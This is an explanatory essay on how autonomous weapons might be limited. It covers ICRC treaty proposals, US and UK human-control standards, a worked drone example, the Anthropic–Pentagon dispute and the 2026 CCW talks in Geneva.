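An army that can't count an autonomous weapon's mistakes can still limit the harm they do. It can restrict what the weapon attacks, where, for how long and how often, or make sure that a person can step in. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons designed or used to attack people, and those whose users can't understand, predict and explain what the weapons will do. Armies could use other autonomous weapons only if they restricted them in these ways and made sure that a person could step in.

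### Limits on targets, area, time and number

The ICRC would confine these weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as warships and radars, whose status a commander can determine before launch. This helps recognition more than any other limit, because it removes the hardest judgement instead of leaving it to software. The limit is harder to keep when there are too many other targets for people to handle, because an army may then be tempted to add ordinary vans and lorries to the target profile.

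Limits on area and time don't make the weapon any better at recognising things, but they give it fewer chances to be wrong. For a weapon that attacks vehicles, a rough estimate is:

false matches = civilian vehicles entering each km² per hour × area in km² × hours × share that fit the profile

As an invented example, suppose one civilian vehicle enters each square kilometre every two hours, and 2 per cent of these vehicles fit the target profile. A weapon that searches 10 km² for two hours would average 0.5 × 10 × 2 × 0.02 = 0.2 false matches, or one for every five launches. If the commander cuts the area to 2 km² and the time to half an hour, the average falls to 0.01, or one for every hundred launches. A column of refugees would raise these figures. A person can also check 2 km² just before launch much more easily than 10 km².

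Jamming can defeat an area limit, because a weapon that has lost satellite navigation may not detect that it has crossed the boundary. In May 2026 a Ukrainian drone hit an oil facility in Latvia by mistake. According to TecnoAndroid's *Armi autonome, il Regno Unito apre all'uccisione senza controllo umano*, one possible explanation is that Russian interference disrupted the drone's autonomous systems. If so, the drone went off course, and no choice of target profile would have prevented the strike.

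A time limit still works after a weapon loses its link to the operator if engineers build in a timer. It is more likely to fail because commanders extend it. Radar crews can keep their radars off until they expect the weapon to run out of fuel, which gives commanders a reason to let it wait longer. An army with many roads to watch and few pilots will also want weapons that can wait for hours.

A cap on the number of attacks a weapon can make limits the damage if it keeps repeating a mistake, and makes the commander's legal assessment more manageable. In the ICRC's view, a commander may weigh the military advantage of several strikes together only if they belong to one attack, for instance on an air-defence system. Otherwise every possible strike needs its own justification. The treaty on cluster munitions offers a partial model. It exempts weapons with fewer than ten explosive submunitions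 if each submunition can detect and engage a single object and has self-destruct and self-deactivation features. But a cap on each weapon does little to limit the total number of attacks, since 500 drones that can each attack once can make 500 attacks.

The ICRC would also allow autonomous weapons only where there are no civilians. This limit mainly protects people from errors that the weapon's designers failed to foresee. It fails when time is short, because a commander may need hours of observation to confirm that a village is empty. Even then, some residents may come back that evening.

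### Stopping the weapon and confirming people

A person who supervises the weapon and can stop it provides a second chance at recognition. They might see that the lorry is an ambulance or that its crew have climbed out with their hands up. They need a picture of the target and enough time to react, so a lost link or a very fast attack removes the safeguard completely. A growing number of targets weakens it more gradually. If one operator supervises 20 drones and each picks a target every five minutes, the operator gets a new target every 15 seconds on average, and sometimes several at once.

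When supervision isn't feasible, the ICRC wants the weapon to destroy or disable itself. A 1907 treaty already required some naval contact mines to become harmless once their users lost control of them. An army could program a drone to abandon its attack whenever it loses the link to its operator. This would fully preserve the human decision, but it would also let the enemy stop every such drone with a jammer, which is the problem autonomy was supposed to solve.

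On the ICRC's reading of the law, an army can't excuse the lack of a human check by saying that the weapon it chose doesn't allow one. If commanders could feasibly have used a weapon that let someone intervene, and this would have reduced civilian harm, the rules on precautions may have required them to use it. A weapon that attacks too fast for anyone to stop is therefore easier to justify against a missile than against a parked vehicle.

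Requiring human confirmation before an attack on a person is stricter than requiring supervision, because the attack does not happen unless someone approves it. This gives a human the chance to judge the particular person being targeted at that moment. The ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people would be stricter still.

A person cannot confirm a target without a communications link to the weapon, and when a list holds thousands of names, confirmation can shrink to the twenty seconds that one Israeli officer described. A drone programmed to attack lorries would also never trigger a requirement to confirm attacks on people, although nearly every moving lorry has a driver.

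### The American and British standards

Governments have mostly avoided writing such specific limits into their policies, preferring general standards for the human role. Campaigners have also proposed a general standard.

Campaigners call for "meaningful human control". The coalition Stop Killer Robots wants to ban autonomous weapons that humans can't meaningfully control or that target people, Anews reports. States have never agreed on a test for "meaningful". On a strict reading, a person has to recognise each target, while on a looser one, a commander has enough control if the limits on the weapon are tight. The same question came up in 2025 about a similar phrase, "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records the chair of the United Nations expert group asking delegates whether people could exercise this control indirectly,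 for instance before the weapon selects its target.

The American standard comes from Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, last revised in 2023. It requires reviewers to check that a weapon's design lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require anyone to approve each attack. Weapons must complete their attacks within the time and area that the commander intended. If they can't, they must stop or get further instructions.

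The directive may soon change. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a June 2026 Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, describes a presidential memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the policy. That period ended in September, but the Pentagon doesn't seem to have published a new version by early December.

Bloomberg also obtained the targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April but did not publish. In a new chapter on the future, the Pentagon envisions moving from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". This would move the person from in the loop to on the loop. The Pentagon adds that faster wars and its adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It also warns against relying too heavily on AI output and keeps commanders responsible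 for obeying the law.

A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets autonomously. This is consistent with the doctrine, because the official was describing current practice and the chapter is about the future. But the Pentagon can still decide which decisions are "critical" and therefore need a human.

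The United States is also reorganising its forces to field these weapons faster. C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026) reported the plan at the start of October and linked it to an acquisition system that can't keep up with technology. By early December, an internal memo had set near-term deadlines for establishing the command (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

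Britain's 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in targeting decisions, which officials have generally taken to mean that a person chooses the target. The Ministry of Defence began reviewing its rules on autonomous systems in February 2026 because it considered them out of date. TecnoAndroid reports that Al Carns, then armed forces minister, suggested that exceptional circumstances could require taking a human out of the decision, though the government still said it had no intention of developing weapons that kill without human control. In June, Semafor relayed a *Financial Times* report that defence officials were considering dropping the requirement that humans always choose targets, with one official arguing that Britain's adversaries "won't care about having a human in the loop".

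The government has since changed, and Cole and Wilkinson (2026) write in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* that the new one has increased its commitment to military AI. The defence minister Luke Pollard repeated the 2022 phrase in an answer to Parliament, reported in UA.News' *UK backs UN work on autonomous weapons document*. He said there must be human involvement in the use of weapons that detect, select and engage targets.

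Pollard's answer doesn't settle whether a person must choose the target, because a commander who only picks the area and launches the weapon is also involved in its use. Ministers could therefore stop requiring a person to choose the target, as campaigners fear, without changing the published standard.

### One drone under three standards

Suppose an army sends a drone to search 10 km² of farmland behind the enemy's front for two hours and attack supply lorries. Soldiers and farmers in the area drive the same models of lorry. A jammer cuts the operator's video link after the first twenty minutes. No standard has an official answer for this case, so the table gives a plausible reading of each.

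| Standard | What people must do | After the link fails |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningful human control, strict reading | See and confirm each lorry | The drone may not attack |
| Meaningful human control, loose reading | Set limits that let them predict what the drone will hit | It may attack only if the prediction still holds |
| US: appropriate levels of human judgment | Review the design, then judge whether to launch | It may attack within the intended area and time |
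| UK: context-appropriate human involvement | Choose the target, on the usual reading | It may not attack, unless ministers accept an exception |

Forty-five minutes into the flight, a farmer drives a lorry full of potatoes into the area. The strict reading protects him because the drone's permission to attack ended 25 minutes earlier. The loose reading should also protect him, because a commander who knew that farmers drove the same lorries as the army couldn't have predicted what the drone would hit and shouldn't have launched it. The American standard leaves more to the commander. The drone's design could pass review because it stays within limits on area and time, even though those limits don't distinguish the farmer's lorry from the army's.

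The law of war applies under all three standards, and a launch in these conditions would probably be unlawful anyway. The standards differ more if the drone's targets are tanks in an empty desert. The loose reading and the American standard would allow the attack after the link failed, and a lawyer might see nothing wrong with it. The strict reading would still forbid it, although there is little doubt about anyone's status unless a crew is trying to surrender. Requiring a person's approval there would put the army at a considerable disadvantage and do little to improve recognition.

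The British standard is the hardest to predict. If officials keep reading it as a duty to choose the target, it works much like the strict reading. If they accept that choosing an area is enough, it becomes hard to distinguish from the American standard.

### Limits set by a supplier

The companies that make the software can also try to set limits. Anthropic supplies AI tools for the Pentagon's classified networks, including for the operations in Iran. According to Bloomberg, Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out because Anthropic insisted that its technology isn't yet reliable enough for what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called "fully autonomous weapons", and that humans should make the final decision to use force. The Pentagon blacklisted the company. A US appeals court had upheld the blacklisting by the start of October, according to a headline on C4ISRNET.

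By their own accounts, Anthropic and the Pentagon are quite close on current practice, since the Pentagon also says that a human is always in the loop. The doctrine's chapter on the future suggests that they differ over later uses, because Anthropic wanted to rule out one that the Pentagon may decide it needs.

A good argument for leaving that decision to the government is that voters can remove a government and commanders answer to courts for what they do with a weapon, while a company could change its terms whenever its commercial interests changed. The argument for listening to the supplier is that it may know better than anyone how its software fails, and a commander can't exercise "appropriate" judgment over a system whose weaknesses nobody has explained. But a supplier could share that knowledge without a veto over how the armed forces use its product.

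In practice, a supplier's limits last only as long as the customer accepts them or has no alternative, and they cover only that supplier's product. This makes them a poor substitute for a rule that binds the armed forces.

### Whether existing law is enough

Russia and the United States, among others, argue that existing law already provides such rules. The law of war applies to every weapon. It prohibits weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military objective, requires attackers to verify their targets, and holds commanders responsible. States that have joined Additional Protocol I must also review the legality of new weapons before using them. A commander who sends a drone to attack farmers' lorries is already breaking the law, and a treaty wouldn't make that clearer. A ban based on the limits of current software could also outlaw a later weapon that spared more civilians than the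 alternatives.

The ICRC's reasoning partly supports this case. It derives most of its proposed limits from existing law, and it accepts that a rigorous review of a new weapon should already impose many of them. But it replies that states disagree about what the law requires. Britain, Norway and France, for example, differ on how certain an attacker must be, and each would apply its own answer in a weapons review. Autonomous weapons are also harder to review, because the reviewer has to predict how the weapon will behave and must start again if machine learning changes how it selects or attacks targets.

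The law places duties on states and people, not on machines. According to ThePrint, the expert group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, told reporters in March 2026 that some states want new rules to close what they see as gaps in accountability. Defenders of existing law can answer that someone always launches the weapon and can be held responsible. That argument works if the person could have foreseen the strike. If they couldn't, there may be nobody to punish, or the person punished may have acted reasonably at the time.

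The ICRC also observes that the most successful bans came before armies had used the weapons in battle, as with certain exploding bullets in 1868 and blinding lasers in 1995. Armies already use autonomous weapons, so these weapons no longer fit the pattern.

Landmines are a closer precedent. States restricted them in 1980 and tightened the restrictions in 1996, and most banned anti-personnel mines in 1997. The number of victims has fallen greatly since, which suggests that a treaty can work even after a weapon is in wide use. But the ICRC acknowledges that military powers have been reluctant to give up these mines before their potential adversaries do, and five European states near Russia have recently left the treaty. Governments that feel threatened might treat a treaty on autonomous weapons the same way.

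Existing law seems adequate for deciding whether a particular attack was wrong. It is much less clear about whether a person must look at the target before an attack, which is the question states most need to agree on.

### The talks in Geneva

States have discussed rules for autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. The CCW works by consensus, so any party can block a decision. At its review conference in 2021, most states wanted to open negotiations on binding rules. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) blamed Russia, the United States, India and Israel for preventing those negotiations. The United States proposed a voluntary code of conduct instead, but few states supported it.

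In 2023 the parties gave the expert group three years to draw up the elements of an instrument, without deciding whether it would be binding. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. The Dutch foreign minister announced the agreement the next day, when the text was not yet public (The Express Tribune, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, 2026).

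The December 2025 draft from the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems indicates what states were discussing. It would prohibit using these weapons to attack civilians. States would also have to refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring any that they couldn't use lawfully, except for the minimum number needed to train troops and develop countermeasures. Most of these provisions restate existing law.

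The draft describes the human role as "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* explains that the phrase moved during the talks from a part of the text about existing law to a part about duties specific to autonomous weapons. In its original position, the phrase would only describe what the law already requires, but after the move it looks more like a new duty.

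Turkey tried to rule out that interpretation when the group presented its final report. According to another United Nations transcript, it said that the references to control and human judgment set no new legal standard and don't require constant direct human control. It also opposed using the text as the basis for a binding treaty. States could therefore agree on the wording and still disagree about whether anyone has to see the target.

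In an August 2026 working paper for the group's final session, the ICRC (2026) recommended that the draft also ban autonomous weapons that target people and limit the targets of other autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature. These two limits would do the most to keep status recognition away from machines.

By then more than 70 states, 66 of them parties to the CCW, had said they were ready to negotiate from the group's text, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). In October the First Committee of the United Nations General Assembly, which deals with disarmament and can decide by majority vote, approved a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. The ICRC, quoted by A News, put the support at 163 states. Some of them may want a non-binding instrument.

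The CCW's next review conference met in Geneva in November. NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026) reports that seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, proposed negotiating a binding agreement. According to Head Topics' *UN states agree to develop rules on lethal autonomous weapons*, about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Some formal meetings were cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure, and the talks ended shortly before 5 a.m. on Saturday.

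The parties agreed to spend two years developing an instrument. Some delegations rejected the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak. The expert group will also recommend the instrument's legal form, which could be a binding protocol. Britain, which had considered existing law sufficient, joined the consensus.

The United Nations disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the mandate a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible. Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted one by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, and Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down". The agreement places no new restriction on any weapon in the meantime.

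States that want stronger rules could negotiate their own treaty outside the CCW, as others did for anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. Human Rights Watch recommended this in 2021. A separate treaty wouldn't need Russian or American consent and could include both limits the ICRC wants. But it would bind only the states that joined, and the countries doing most to develop these weapons would probably stay out. Those countries do take part in the CCW talks, but each can insist on wording loose enough to permit what it already does.
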